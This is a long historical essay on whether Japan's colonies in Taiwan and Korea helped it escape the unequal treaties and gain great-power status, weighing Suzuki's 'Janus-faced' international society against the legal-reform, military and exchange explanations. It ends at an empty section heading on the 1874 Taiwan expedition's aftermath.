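# Japan's colonial rule in Taiwan and Korea as a route to great-power status

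## Japan's rise from unequal treaties to empire, and the claim to be tested

In the 1850s Japan signed treaties under which foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls and the Japanese government could not set its own import duties. By 1912 a standard work on international law listed Japan among the world's eight great powers. Over the same half-century Japan acquired an overseas empire, chiefly Taiwan, which China ceded in 1895, and Korea, which Japan annexed in 1910. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Meiji Generation* describes the outcome as "the first modern, non-Western great power". Many histories, especially school and college textbooks, say that Japan won equal treatment from the Western states partly by ruling its neighbours. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what exactly is being claimed and on the order of events.

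### What the treaties took away

From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, limited foreign contact to some trade with the Chinese and the Dutch and diplomacy with Korea. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships into what is now Tokyo Bay with a letter asking for trade, and promised to return the next year with a larger fleet. The shogun's government gave way, and an agreement in 1854 opened two ports where American ships could take on supplies. In July 1858 the American consul-general, Townsend Harris, secured a much fuller treaty.

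Article III of the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, opened more ports where Americans could live and lease land. Article IV tied import duties to a tariff appended to the treaty and forbade Japan to charge Americans more. Under Article VI, American consular courts tried Americans for offences against Japanese and punished the guilty under American law, while Japanese courts tried Japanese for offences against Americans. Japan could post consuls in American ports, but the treaty gave them no equivalent courts, so Japanese residents there lived under American law. Neither side could ask for changes until July 1872, and the treaty had no expiry date.

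An unequal treaty gives foreigners legal and trading privileges in a country without giving that country the same in return. Fuess (2014), in *Informal Imperialism and the 1879 Hesperia Incident*, counts such agreements between Japan and sixteen countries from 1858 onwards. Most contained the same four elements: extraterritoriality, designated treaty ports, low fixed tariffs, and a most-favoured-nation clause. Extraterritoriality gave foreigners the right to be tried by their own consuls instead of local courts. The fixed tariffs denied Japan tariff autonomy, the right to set its own import duties. The most-favoured-nation clause made the system hard to take apart because any privilege that one power negotiated passed to all the others.

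The best-known case of a foreigner brought before a consul involved the *Normanton*, a British cargo steamer that ran aground and sank between Yokohama and Kobe in October 1886. The captain, John William Drake, escaped in the lifeboats with European crew members. All 25 Japanese passengers drowned. Because Drake was British, no Japanese court could try him. The British consular court in Kobe cleared him, and the consul stated that the passengers had not understood instructions in English to get into the boats. After an uproar in the Japanese press, the Japanese authorities charged him in the higher British court at Yokohama. The judge found Drake guilty of criminal negligence, sentenced him to three months in prison, and ruled that the families had no claim to compensation.

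People often leave out the second trial when they retell the story. Consular courts were probably less uniformly unfair than their critics said. Baba Tatsui, a critic who had studied law in London, wrote in 1876 that the consuls' interest lay in protecting their countrymen. The historian Richard Chang, in *The Chishima Case* (1975), calls the belief that such courts seldom gave Japanese a fair hearing a "farreaching generalization". But the grievance was also about jurisdiction, since a Japanese governor had to go as a petitioner to a British judge in Yokohama to get a British captain punished for deaths off the Japanese coast.

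Disputes over extraterritoriality went beyond criminal trials. In July 1879, the German steamer *Hesperia* reached the entrance to Tokyo Bay from Kobe, where there was cholera. Japanese officials stopped the ship and ordered it to the quarantine grounds at Nagaura. The German consul and a German naval surgeon inspected it and found no disease, and the German minister told the captain to sail on to Yokohama. According to Fuess, the dispute was over whether Japanese health regulations bound foreign ships at all. The treaty powers disagreed on this, and the United States had applied the Japanese rules to its own ships without amendment.

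In 1869 Iwakura Tomomi, a leading figure in Japanese foreign policy, wrote of foreign officials exercising jurisdiction in Japan: "Our country has never before known such shame and disgrace."

### Reform and two wars

The last Tokugawa shogun stepped down in 1867. In 1868 a new government took power in the name of the young emperor Mutsuhito, a change known as the Meiji Restoration after the name of his reign. The new leaders introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, built railways and arsenals, and modelled their constitution and army on Germany's and their navy on Britain's. They also wanted the treaties rewritten. Iwakura led a large mission to America and Europe in 1871–73 chiefly for that purpose, but the treaties stayed in force. Western diplomats repeatedly told the Japanese to reform their government and courts first. Two foreign ministers, Inoue Kaoru and Ōkuma Shigenobu,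 resigned in the late 1880s because they could find no terms that the powers, their colleagues and the Japanese public would all accept.

In 1876, while Japan was trying to escape its own unequal treaties, it imposed one on Korea. The treaty required Korea to open three ports to Japanese trade.

Korea was then a tributary of China, and the two wars that followed both began as contests for control of it. In 1894 the Korean king asked China for troops against a rebellion by the Tonghak, a religious movement with a large following among the poor. Japan also sent troops, and the two armies fought. In November 1894 Japanese forces took Port Arthur, a Chinese naval base on the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria. In February 1895 they took the other main base, Weihaiwei, and captured what remained of China's northern fleet.

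None of this fighting had taken place in Taiwan. The Japanese government deliberately sought the island, as JACAR, Japan's official archive centre for Asian records, explains in *Towards peace*. Japanese negotiators kept Taiwan and the Pescadores, a group of small islands beside it, out of the armistice of 30 March 1895. Japanese troops had begun landing on the Pescadores a week earlier, so that China would have to bargain over islands it was already losing. The episode is good evidence that Japan wanted Taiwan, but it does not show why.

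China's chief negotiator, Li Hongzhang, signed the Treaty of Shimonoseki on 17 April. Under the terms reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace*, China recognised Korea as fully independent, ceded Taiwan, the Pescadores and the southern part of the Liaodong region, and agreed to pay 200 million taels of silver. Under Article VI, the most important for Japan's status, China's existing treaties with the European powers were to "serve as a basis" for a new commercial treaty with Japan, and Japanese subjects would have most-favoured-nation treatment until it was concluded. Japan therefore gained the European powers' position in Chinese ports four years before foreign consular courts in Japan closed.

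Six days later, in what became known as the Triple Intervention, the envoys of Russia, Germany and France called at the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo and advised Japan to give up Liaodong. The three governments argued that Japanese possession of the peninsula would threaten Beijing and make Korean independence nominal. The Japanese cabinet feared an attack if it refused. It considered calling an international conference and asking Britain and the United States to get the demand withdrawn, but neither country would help, and Japan gave way. Under a convention of November 1895, it returned the peninsula to China for a further 30 million taels. By 1899 Germany, Russia and France had each leased Chinese territory, and Russia's lease covered Port Arthur, on the peninsula Japan had returned. Britain also took Weihaiwei.

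Japan had to fight for control of Taiwan even after China ceded it. The Asia-Pacific Journal article *Imperial Japan's Forever War, 1895-1945* (2021) treats this fighting as a separate war, for which Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine to Japan's war dead, enshrined 1,130 men who died between 1895 and 1898. The article also cites estimates that 30,000 to 50,000 Korean rebels died in a second Tonghak rising, against the Japanese army, in 1894–95. Japanese registers list no deaths in action for that campaign, but historians have found one, which the army had recorded under a battle against Chinese troops.

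After 1895 Russia replaced China as Japan's rival in Korea. In 1903 Japan offered to recognise Russian rights in Manchuria if Russia would stay out of Korea, but Russia refused. Japan attacked the Russian fleet in February 1904, two years after becoming Britain's ally, and by the summer of 1905 had beaten Russia on land and at sea. Japan lost far more lives than in its war with China, with 88,429 dead enshrined at Yasukuni compared with 13,619 from the earlier war. The peace treaty, which US President Theodore Roosevelt helped to arrange, gave Japan the southern half of Sakhalin and Russia's foothold at Port Arthur. It also removed Japan's last rival in Korea, which Japan made a protectorate in 1905 and annexed in 1910.

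A protectorate is a state that keeps its name and ruler while another state controls its foreign relations and often its government. In the 1912 edition of *International Law*, the jurist Lassa Oppenheim notes that when Russia appointed a consul-general in 1906 to Korea, then a Japanese protectorate, it had to accept that Japan would grant the official permission to act. He wrote that protectorates outside Europe were "nothing else than the first step to annexation".

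### Standing and territory side by side

Oppenheim distinguished legal equality from great-power status. Legal equality belonged to every full member of what he called the Family of Nations, the group of states that recognised one another as equals under shared rules of law. Each member had one vote, and none could claim jurisdiction over another. A great power was a state that the strongest states also treated as one of themselves and consulted on major questions. No law conferred that rank. Oppenheim attributed it to a state's "actual size and strength", and held that Japan attained it through its war with China in 1895.

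The legal gains have firmer dates. According to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*, the agreement that ended British consular courts in Japan was signed on 16 July 1894 and entered into force on 17 July 1899. UK Parliament's *Supplementary Convention between Great Britain and Japan* records that Japan gave notice in July 1910 to end the limits on its duties on British goods, with effect a year later.

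| Date | Standing | Territory |
|---|---|---|
| July 1894 | Britain signs away its consular courts in Japan, with effect from 1899 | None |
| April 1895 | Victory over China; treaty privileges there on the European model | Taiwan, the Pescadores and Liaodong |
| November 1895 | Japan yields to Russia, Germany and France | Liaodong goes back to China |
| July 1899 | Extraterritoriality ends | None |
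| 1902 | Alliance with Britain | None |
| 1905 | Victory over Russia | Southern Sakhalin, the foothold at Port Arthur, protectorate over Korea |
| July–August 1910 | Notice to Britain that the tariff limits will end | Annexation of Korea |
| July 1911 | Tariff autonomy | None |

Britain signed its revised treaty with Japan in July 1894, some days before the war with China began and nine months before Japan owned Taiwan. That timing is awkward for any account in which conquest leads to equality. Macmillan's *Japan as an Imperial Power*, part of a college textbook, reports that the victories over China and Russia "changed the way European nations looked at Japan", then goes straight on to the end of extraterritoriality in 1899 and the recovery of tariff control in 1911. A student would naturally take the victories for the cause. The victories came too late to explain Britain's decision to sign,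 though they may have made the other treaty powers readier to follow.

The rows for 1895 and 1905 each mark a war in which Japan defeated a large empire and acquired territory. If foreigners thought more of Japan afterwards, they may have been impressed by its colonies or its fleet, and the dates alone do not show which.

### One claim or three

The common claim is that Japan's leaders wanted the West to treat them as equals, took colonies because great powers had them, and so won Western acceptance. Textbooks seldom spell out every step. Two school texts describe what the Japanese wanted. *Modernization in Japan* (2024), from Dearborn Schools in the United States, attributes Japanese expansion largely to national pride and a determination "to show the world that they were a powerful nation". History Crunch's *Japan in the Age of Imperialism* says that leaders who wanted equal treatment saw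 an empire as "proof of strength and prestige". Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* goes further, stating that "Expansion proved that Japan was strong", and a college course reading from Core2Learn says Europeans were "generally impressed by Japan's conquests", though still inclined to rank the country as second-rate on grounds of race. An essay at E-International Relations goes further still, arguing that Japan had to be seen as the equal of the Western empires to hold off foreign imperialism.

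Not every textbook agrees. Robert Strayer's world history, published by Macmillan, credits the revision of the treaties to Japan's economic growth, openness to trade and adoption of Western "civilization and enlightenment". It presents empire as a common practice among industrial great powers at the time, which Japan also followed. On this account, colonies did little to make Japan a great power.

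These writers make at least three claims: that Japan's leaders sought colonies for the sake of status (the motive claim), that colonies brought status (the effect claim), and that Japan could not have had that status without them (the necessity claim). It helps to separate them because a historian would look for evidence of each in a different place.

Evidence for the motive claim has to come from Japanese decision-makers, preferably from papers not written for the public, since a minister might present a strategic aim as a matter of national honour, or the reverse. The evidence also has to show how much status mattered relative to other motives. A teaching essay from the University of Pittsburgh puts the desire for equality first among the causes of expansion, alongside strategic need and access to raw materials and markets in East Asia, and a minister could have held all three motives at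 once. Even complete proof of the motive would not settle the other claims, because people often pursue things that do not get them what they want.

The Japanese papers are nearly useless for testing the effect claim, which depends on how officials in London, Washington, St Petersburg and elsewhere reasoned when they gave up a privilege, signed an alliance or raised no objection. The claim gains support if they cited Japan's government of Taiwan, but not if they cited its battleships or law codes. The Triple Intervention shows that conquest did not automatically bring acceptance. Three powers let Japan keep Taiwan but forced it out of Liaodong within the same year, which suggests that they cared more about where Japan had colonies than whether it had them.

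The claim that Japan needed colonies is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the 1890s without Taiwan and the evidence has to come from other states. A state that reached the same standing without subject territories would count heavily against the claim, while one that reformed its laws and built up its army, but held no colonies and was still denied that standing, would support it. The answer may also differ for legal equality and great-power rank. Oppenheim, writing about China, Persia and Siam in 1912, thought Japan's example proved that full membership of the Family of Nations "depends entirely upon their own efforts", and he did not list colonies among the conditions. But he was stating the rules as a lawyer understood them, and nearly all the governments that applied those rules had empires.

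## Four explanations of why the great powers accepted Japan

Much of the theoretical debate about how Japan gained its standing starts from the English School, a group of international relations scholars who see world politics as a society with rules as well as a contest for power. In *The Expansion of International Society* (1984), Hedley Bull and Adam Watson defined an international society as a group of states that have agreed on common rules and institutions for dealing with one another and see a shared interest in keeping them. They argued that this society began in Europe and spread as other governments learned its rules and existing members admitted them.

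### Meeting the standard of civilization

To enter international society as an equal, a state had to meet the standard of civilization, a nineteenth-century European test of law, government and conduct. The classic study is Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). Under Gong's criteria, a state had to protect the lives, rights and property of foreigners, run a reasonably efficient bureaucracy, have some capacity to defend itself, keep international law, maintain channels for diplomacy, and conform to the accepted norms and practices of "civilized" states. It did not have to hold colonies. Gong and Hidemi Suganami, who wrote the chapter on Japan in Bull and Watson's volume, trace Japan's entry through domestic modernisation, European-style diplomacy and attendance at international conferences.

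Suganami and Gong both noticed how Japan treated its neighbours, but neither counted this among the reasons the powers admitted Japan. In their accounts, Japan got in by reforming itself. Suganami wrote that Japan was applying what it had learnt from the West, and called the substance of its dealings with its neighbours "an exercise in power politics". Gong noted that Japan modelled its unequal treaty with Korea on the ones it had signed itself. He put this down partly to selfishness and partly to a belief that Japan should lead Asia in holding off the Western powers.

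Gong's last criterion, however, can be read broadly. If the accepted practices of civilized states in the 1880s included ruling other peoples, a state seeking to join them might well have concluded that it should do the same.

### A society with two faces

Shogo Suzuki's doctoral thesis, *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society* (2005), argues that Japan's leaders reached much the same conclusion. His article *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society* (2005) makes the argument for Japan alone, and his book *Civilization and Empire* (2009) covers both countries. Suzuki uses "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces, to make the point that European states followed one set of rules among themselves and another towards everyone else.

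The great powers recognised one another's sovereignty, made law by agreement and aimed, at least nominally, at coexistence. They ranked other peoples by how civilised they thought them, and claimed a duty to spread good government and economic progress among them, by force if necessary. They also held that one state could take over part of another's sovereignty. In 1883 the jurist James Lorimer put the ranking into legal form. He divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, who were owed full political recognition, partial political recognition and "natural or mere human recognition" respectively. Suzuki notes that Japan belonged to the middle group, along with China, Persia and Siam.

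The same institutions therefore affected European states and other peoples differently. International law gave European states some protection from conquest, but it also gave them legal grounds for taking land elsewhere. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, diplomats tried to keep rivalry over Africa from turning into war between Europeans. Colonisers often tricked African rulers into signing treaties, and they were anxious to get the signatures because another European state might successfully challenge a claim that lacked proper papers.

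Suzuki treats the two faces as ideal types. He concedes that by the 1870s the European powers deeply distrusted one another and coexisted imperfectly, that pressure on the "uncivilized" varied by region, and that China and Japan escaped outright colonisation. But he contends that the difference in treatment was large enough for any government that was treated worse to notice.

A state that wanted to join international society had to behave as its members did, and the leading members "civilized" other people. Suzuki sees Japan doing this in two ways. It removed what was left of the old East Asian order, in which lesser rulers paid tribute to greater ones. To do so, it fixed its borders and absorbed the Ryukyu Kingdom, which had paid tribute to both China and Japan. It also took on the role of civilizer, sending troops against Taiwanese villagers in 1874 and pressing Western-style diplomacy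 and government on Korea. In Suzuki's view, this was part of the same effort as the constitution and the railways. Others have used his phrase since. It appears as "the Janus-faced international society" in a University of Oxford notice for a talk by Tomoko Okagaki, whose *The Logic of Conformity* (2013) is about Japan's entry.

Suzuki notes that some European states lacked the means for civilizing missions, yet took their superiority over Asian and African states for granted, and that many of the smaller ones signed unequal treaties with non-European states. Ruling colonies therefore cannot have been a general condition of membership. At most, it was an extra test for outsiders whose civilization was in doubt, and showing that existing members applied such a test would require evidence from them.

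### How a newcomer learns the rules

Suzuki takes his account of learning from two sociologists, Theodore Long and Jeffrey Hadden. They describe socialization as the process by which a group turns newcomers into members. Existing members show newcomers how to behave, reward or punish them, and eventually certify them as belonging. Newcomers must know the rules, then be able to apply them, and finally commit to being judged by them.

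Suzuki derives three stages from this. In *adaptation*, a government knows the rules and changes its behaviour, but is likely to revert once the pressure lifts. In *strategic learning*, it can also apply the rules and carries out limited reforms, but it doesn't accept the rules as the standard for its own conduct. In *emulative learning*, it is also committed to the rules. It copies the states that seem to be thriving, and in doing so changes its idea of what kind of state it is and what it wants.

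Suzuki places China mostly in strategic learning. Its officials introduced Western weapons and industry and used European diplomacy with Europeans, but they kept tributary relations with their neighbours and did little to reform their political institutions. Japan moved on to emulative learning. Both countries had faced European gunboats and wanted to be rich and strong, but he argues that only Japan also wanted its reforms to impress the existing members.

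The scheme is meant to explain why Japan began to impose unequal treaties after its encounter with the West, which the English School did not explain. Part of Suzuki's answer is that Japan dealt mainly with Britain, France, Russia and the United States. The first three were already imperial powers, and the United States became one when it took the Philippines in 1898. A newcomer to a group has most to gain from copying its most powerful members. Suzuki adds that groups define themselves partly by whom they exclude, so Japanese writers who wanted their country to count as civilized had a reason to describe Korea and China as backward.

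He thinks the Meiji leaders were sincere in this. He calls them "creatures of their time" and says it would be a mistake to suppose they could stand outside the beliefs of the age and use them cynically.

### Where the evidence stops

Suzuki relies mainly on the writings of Chinese and Japanese elites. His Japanese sources include Foreign Ministry documents, memoranda by ministers, the diary of the statesman Kido Takayoshi, the official record of the Iwakura mission and the essays of the liberal writer Fukuzawa Yukichi. For China, he uses the papers of officials such as Li Hongzhang. He also uses printed British diplomatic papers up to 1888 and American ones from the 1860s. His study ends in 1895, the year Japan acquired Taiwan.

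These are good sources for the claim that Japanese leaders wanted colonies for status, though even here they need careful reading. In an 1884 memorandum, Hanabusa Yoshimoto, Japan's minister to Russia, asked his foreign minister whether Japan should join the Europeans in developing "barbarous" lands. Suzuki takes this as a sign that the idea of a civilizing role had reached policymakers. But Hanabusa was writing while France and China were at war, and he wanted Japan to occupy Taiwan before France did. Suzuki answers that a government had to decide what kind of power it was before it could settle such a strategic question. That may be so, but the memorandum would also support the view that strategy came first.

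The thesis offers much less on whether colonies actually brought Japan status. In Suzuki's scheme, existing members certify new ones, but his Western documents stop before the treaty of 1894, the alliance of 1902 and the later agreements over Korea. He does quote the British minister to Japan, Harry Parkes, who called the 1874 expedition a "false step" taken to satisfy "national conceit". In his conclusion, Suzuki dates Japan's great-power status to its victory over Russia in 1905, but someone who credited the army and navy would give the same date.

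He says he is interested in how ideas changed in Japan and, to a lesser extent, China, and he disclaims any single-cause theory of Japanese imperialism. He did not set out to prove that colonies won Japan its rank, so anyone who cites him for that claim would need evidence he does not provide.

The comparison with China is also less decisive than it looks. The Qing dynasty dealt with Tibetans and Mongols through a special office for "barbarians" and took tribute from Korea, but Europeans still did not regard it as civilized. Suzuki could reply that the Qing ruled in the wrong way, through ritual and hierarchy instead of treaties and Western administration. But if his argument depends on the form of government, it is somewhat closer to Gong's.

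Suzuki's criticism of the English School is sound. Bull and his colleagues knew that European empires had carried the rules abroad, but they say little about conquest in their account of how China and Japan joined international society. Suzuki gives two reasons for this. They were preoccupied with whether states without a common culture could share institutions, so they looked for signs that the institutions had spread. They also took their picture of Europe from the early nineteenth-century writer A. H. L. Heeren. Suzuki follows Edward Keene, another critic of the school, in arguing that Heeren wanted to show Napoleon's empire as a breach of Europe's traditional order, and so had little reason to dwell on Britain's empire overseas.

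Suzuki shows that the English School told a flattering story about the international society Japan joined. But an account that leaves out the colonies can still be right about why Japan was admitted. The members may have given up their own courts in Japan only because Japan had reformed its legal system. Japan could have taken colonies because powerful members did so, rather than to gain admission.

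### Belief or instrument

Other scholars doubt that Japan's leaders took "civilization" as seriously as Suzuki thinks. In *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Junnan Lai argues that the term was so vague in nineteenth-century international law that it became a cover for power politics. Japan exploited this vagueness in its struggle for membership, and its political and intellectual elites used international law as a weapon against China during and after the war of 1894–95. Lai thinks the Chinese were slower to see how the term could be used.

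Mohammad Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, agrees that Japanese scholars took up the European standard for instrumental purposes, but disagrees about their goal. He thinks that they used its language to reassert Japan's supremacy in East Asia, and that the wish for supremacy long predated Perry's arrival. In the seventh century, the Japanese government angered the Chinese court by calling its ruler the "Son of Heaven", a title customarily reserved for China's emperor. Japan also claimed to rank above Korea, which never accepted this. In 1609 the Satsuma domain in southern Japan sent troops to Ryukyu and took control of its economy, while officially leaving the kingdom independent to avoid trouble with China.

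If Shahabuddin is right, Japan looked down on its neighbours before Europe influenced it, and Suzuki's emulative learning explains the vocabulary and methods of Meiji expansion better than the motive for it. However, Shahabuddin does not claim that the older ideas caused the later empire, and he worked largely from translations and secondary studies. Suzuki would accept some of this argument, since his thesis describes Japan's earlier attempts to take China's place at the top of the regional hierarchy. In another chapter, he also remarks that English School histories of relations with the non-European world typically begin only in the late nineteenth century.

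The dispute matters for judging Japan's motive. Lai argues that Japan used talk of civilization to win membership among the great powers, which makes status the aim, whereas Shahabuddin argues that Japan used it to dominate the region, which makes Western approval closer to a means. The dispute matters much less to why the powers accepted Japan, since a cynical display of civilized rule could have impressed London as much as a sincere one.

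### Four routes to acceptance

Four explanations of why the powers accepted Japan draw on these writers and on the theory that ranks states by force. The explanations overlap, and a historian could accept more than one, but each is true only if a different chain of events took place.

The demonstration explanation builds on Suzuki's argument and adds the half it leaves out. It holds that ruling a colony proved to the powers that Japan was itself civilized. For this to work, European and American officials had to believe that civilized states were the ones fit to govern others. Japan then had to take a territory and govern it in a way they recognized as civilized, with courts, schools, public health and order. News of this had to reach policymakers abroad. They had to conclude that a nation able to civilize others must be civilized, and then give Japan something they would otherwise have withheld.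 The explanation depends on Japan both having colonies and governing them well. Suzuki mentions the revulsion in Europe at Belgium's exploitation of the Congo, which suggests that a colony could also ruin its ruler's reputation.

In the exchange explanation, the great powers accepted Japan because they wanted its consent to their own territorial claims. Imperial powers all held territory that a rival might challenge. Once Japan had possessions or claims of its own and could make trouble for other people's, each side needed the other's consent. The powers approved Japan's gains, Japan approved theirs, and through this bargaining they began to consult Japan as they consulted other great powers. Suzuki comes closest to this when he describes European diplomats balancing spheres of influence in Africa and legitimating one another's gains, though he does not make it the reason for Japan's acceptance.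 Colonies are essential again, but as things to trade, so the powers did not have to admire Japan, and a recognised claim would do as well as a well-run province. The difficulty is that Japan's consent was worth having only if Japan was already strong, so the exchange explanation depends on the military one.

According to the military explanation, the powers accepted Japan because its army and navy made it useful as an ally and dangerous as an enemy. This explanation draws on realism, particularly Kenneth Waltz's argument that states have no world government to protect them, so they must look to their own survival and copy whatever works. Japan copied European arms and beat China and then Russia, and other governments adjusted to its strength. The colonies were spoils of the same wars and may have added a harbour or a buffer, but on this view Japan would have risen without them. Gong writes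 that after the Triple Intervention many Japanese likewise concluded that "only force mattered in international relations", although Suzuki thinks this makes them sound more naive before the intervention than they were.

Suzuki objects that Waltz's realism treats what states want as fixed and so cannot explain why Japan began to behave like a European empire when it did. Suzuki also argues that military strength alone did not secure a state the protection of international society's rules, because the members demanded that it remake itself on their model. China is a poor test of this second claim because it bought modern weapons but then lost the war. Its case doesn't show how the powers would have treated a state that won its wars without changing its institutions.

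The legal reform explanation is the part of the English School's explanation that concerns law. Foreign governments said they kept consular courts because local courts could not be trusted with their subjects. Japan wrote new codes, trained judges and adopted a constitution. Once foreign governments thought the new system adequate, they had no good reason to keep the old privileges, and Japan became a full member of international society. Colonies play no part in this explanation. Makiko Miyazaki's *Master Practitioner of International Law* (2022) takes a related view. It traces Japan's rise from 1853 to 1905 through its practice of international law, focusing on how Japan used law with other states rather than on the codes it enacted at home. A government may argue treaties very well even if its own courts are poor.

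### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations are consistent with the fact that Japan had both an empire and a seat among the powers by 1911. They lead to different predictions about the order of events, what officials wrote to one another, and how other states fared.

| Explanation | Role of colonies | Order of events | Arguments in cabinet and foreign ministry papers | States without colonies |
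|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Essential, as proof of civilization | Concessions come after Japan has governed a colony long enough for foreigners to judge | Officials cite good colonial government as a reason to concede | Non-European states stay unequal even after reforming their laws |
| Exchange | Essential, as something to trade | Acceptance comes in or alongside agreements about territory | Officials weigh the safety of their own possessions against Japan's claims | They may gain legal equality but have little part in great-power bargains |
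| Military | By-product of victory | Standing rises after victories and naval growth, even when no land changes hands | Officials count ships and troops, and the cost of having Japan as an enemy | Strong states rank high without colonies; weak states with colonies do not |
| Legal reform | None | Concessions follow new codes and courts, or depend on them | Officials discuss judges, codes and the safety of their subjects | They gain equality once they make similar reforms |

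Demonstration and exchange are the easiest to confuse because in both, colonies helped Japan gain status, but they imply different roles for Taiwan and Korea. If good administration impressed the powers, Taiwan should dominate the early record, because Japan had governed it for ten years before making Korea a protectorate. If the powers were trading approvals, Korea should dominate, because Russia contested it, whereas the three powers that intervened in 1895 had let Japan keep Taiwan. Reports of Japanese brutality should also have damaged Japan's standing if the powers saw colonial rule as proof of civilization, but made little difference if they saw it as something to bargain with.

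Two events already described show how to use the table. Britain decided to give up its consular courts before Japan had beaten China or owned Taiwan, which fits the legal reform explanation best. The demonstration explanation fits this decision poorly unless Japan's earlier treatment of Taiwan, Ryukyu and Korea counts as the proof. Suzuki's account allows for that, but the more Japan's acceptance depended on its actions in the 1870s and 1880s, the less it depended on its later rule of Taiwan and Korea. The Triple Intervention fits the military explanation, since Japan gave way to three powers it could not fight. It also fits the exchange explanation, because Japan had taken a peninsula that Russia cared about and had given Russia nothing in return.

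The column on government papers needs the most caution, because ministers give reasons that will persuade colleagues and leave out what everyone in the room takes for granted. If British officials had absorbed the lesson of Taiwan, as a defender of the demonstration explanation could argue, they might have left it out of one memorandum, but they are less likely to have left it out of a whole run of them. Suzuki's own method also counts against this defence. He holds that governments reveal the norms they live by in the arguments they use to justify themselves, and he reads Japanese documents on that basis. British and American documents should be read the same way. If the norm influenced London or Washington, someone there should have appealed to it when the government was deciding whether to concede.

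Consular courts were a legal privilege with a legal justification, so legal reform could explain why they ended but have little to do with the British alliance or great-power rank. Oppenheim emphasised size and strength in his account of rank, which puts him closer to Waltz than to Gong. Even Gong's standard included some capacity for self-defence, so legal reform alone would not have fully met it.

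## What Japanese leaders and writers said empire was for

Japanese officials were discussing how to take Taiwan in 1872, twenty-three years before China ceded it. Over the next half-century ministers, soldiers and journalists wrote a great deal about what an empire would do for Japan, and a few writers argued that Japan should not have one. Their statements are evidence only about Japan's motives, and because most of the writers were trying to persuade someone, the audience for each statement matters.

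### The 1874 expedition to Taiwan

In December 1871 a ship from the Ryukyu Kingdom ran aground on the Hengchun peninsula, at the southern end of Taiwan, and indigenous villagers killed fifty-four of those aboard. Barclay (2017), in *From Wet Diplomacy to Scorched Earth*, writes that the killings brought East Asia's tribute-based order into conflict with the Western system of states. Ryukyu paid tribute to both China and Japan, so it was unclear whether the dead were Japanese subjects. The mountains of Hengchun lay at the margins of Chinese administration, which made it hard to punish the killers or even recover the bodies.

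*The First Japanese effort to colonize Taiwan and the Chinese Reaction* (Mavropoulos, 2018) gives the fullest account of what followed. In August 1872 the vice-governor of Kagoshima, in southern Japan, asked the government for warships to punish the villagers "for the sake of imperial prestige". In October the American minister in Tokyo, Charles DeLong, told the Japanese foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi, that Taiwan would belong to the first state to take it. DeLong feared that Japan and China might act together against the West and wanted to draw Japan away from China. He introduced Soejima to Charles LeGendre, a former American consul at Amoy, on the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. LeGendre had pressed China to take proper control of Hengchun after villagers there killed American sailors in 1867. He became an adviser to the Japanese Foreign Ministry.

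LeGendre supplied the legal argument. China claimed all of Taiwan but did not govern the indigenous territory. He read international law to mean that a claim without administration was invalid, and that a civilized state willing to govern the land could take it. Five years earlier, while exploring the island, he had called the same territory "Chinese in fact". In June 1873 the Japanese diplomat Yanagiwara Sakimitsu raised the matter in Beijing. Chinese officials told him that they had set up prefectures for the indigenous people they had subdued, and that the rest were beyond Chinese civilization and jurisdiction. The Japanese took this as an admission that the land had no owner.

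Mizuno's *Qing China's Reaction* quotes a letter that Li Henian, the viceroy responsible for Taiwan, sent to the Japanese commander in May 1874. Li granted that state ordinances might not have reached people in the remote mountains, but he insisted that they lived on Chinese territory. He did not accept that a state lost land by not governing it, and he cited the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel to accuse Japan of breaking international law.

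Leaders in Tokyo disagreed mostly about cost and the risk of war. Soejima told a colleague in February 1873 that he could get half of Taiwan by negotiation and the rest within four or five years. Inoue Kaoru, then finance minister, was happy to annex foreign territory but thought the country could not afford an expedition. That October the government split over whether to invade Korea, and Soejima and others who had wanted to invade resigned. In February 1874 the cabinet approved an expedition to Taiwan and gave it 500,000 yen.

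Officially, the troops were going to punish the killers. According to Eskildsen, in *Suitable Ships and the Hard Work of Imperialism*, the more important purpose was to plant colonies along Taiwan's east coast, hoping to take over the whole island within a few years. The preparations support this. The commander, Saigō Tsugumichi, intended to give his men plots of land, and the troops were called "colonizing soldiers". Ōkuma Shigenobu, who had succeeded Inoue at the finance ministry, began buying seed. The government promised LeGendre the governorship if Japan kept the island. In a memorandum of March 1874, LeGendre told Ōkuma that Japan should talk of punishing and civilizing the villagers, but that its "real object will be the annexation of aboriginal Formosa" (Formosa was the usual Western name for Taiwan).

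Japanese leaders had expected Western governments to approve of an attack on people who had murdered castaways. But the British and American ministers in Tokyo objected that Japan was about to invade Chinese territory, and withdrew their countries' ships and most of their citizens from the expedition. The cabinet postponed the expedition on 19 April. Saigō, who was waiting at Nagasaki with more than 3,600 restless men, sent the first of them anyway. The government approved his decision afterwards.

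The fighting was brief. On 22 May Japanese troops killed between thirty and fifty people from Mudan, the village they held responsible, and in early June they burned it. Over the whole campaign, twelve Japanese died as a result of the fighting and 530 died of disease. The planned colonies were never started. Douglas Cassel, an American naval officer who was supposed to help found one, complained to LeGendre that the only suitable ship available was a paddle steamer that the Japanese government used to look after its lighthouses.

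Ōkubo Toshimichi, the home minister and the most powerful man in the government, went to Beijing in September to negotiate. The talks nearly collapsed before the British minister there, Thomas Wade, brokered a settlement, which the two sides signed on 31 October. China accepted that Japan had acted legitimately to protect its subjects and promised to keep order among the villagers. It also agreed to pay 500,000 taels of silver, 100,000 for the victims' families and the rest for the roads and buildings the Japanese were leaving behind. Saigō's force went home in December. The expedition had cost at least 7.7 million yen, and the Chinese payment covered about a tenth of that.

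Japan's 1874 expedition to Taiwan also strengthened its claim to Ryukyu less than some writers suppose. Nishida Masaru, in *Japan, the Ryukyus and the Taiwan Expedition of 1874*, says the expedition's most important triumph was Chinese recognition of the islands as Japanese territory. Eskildsen, in *Whither East Asia?* (2005), answers that the Qing dynasty and the Ryukyuan monarchy both contested Japan's claim for many years afterwards.

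### Imitation and its rivals

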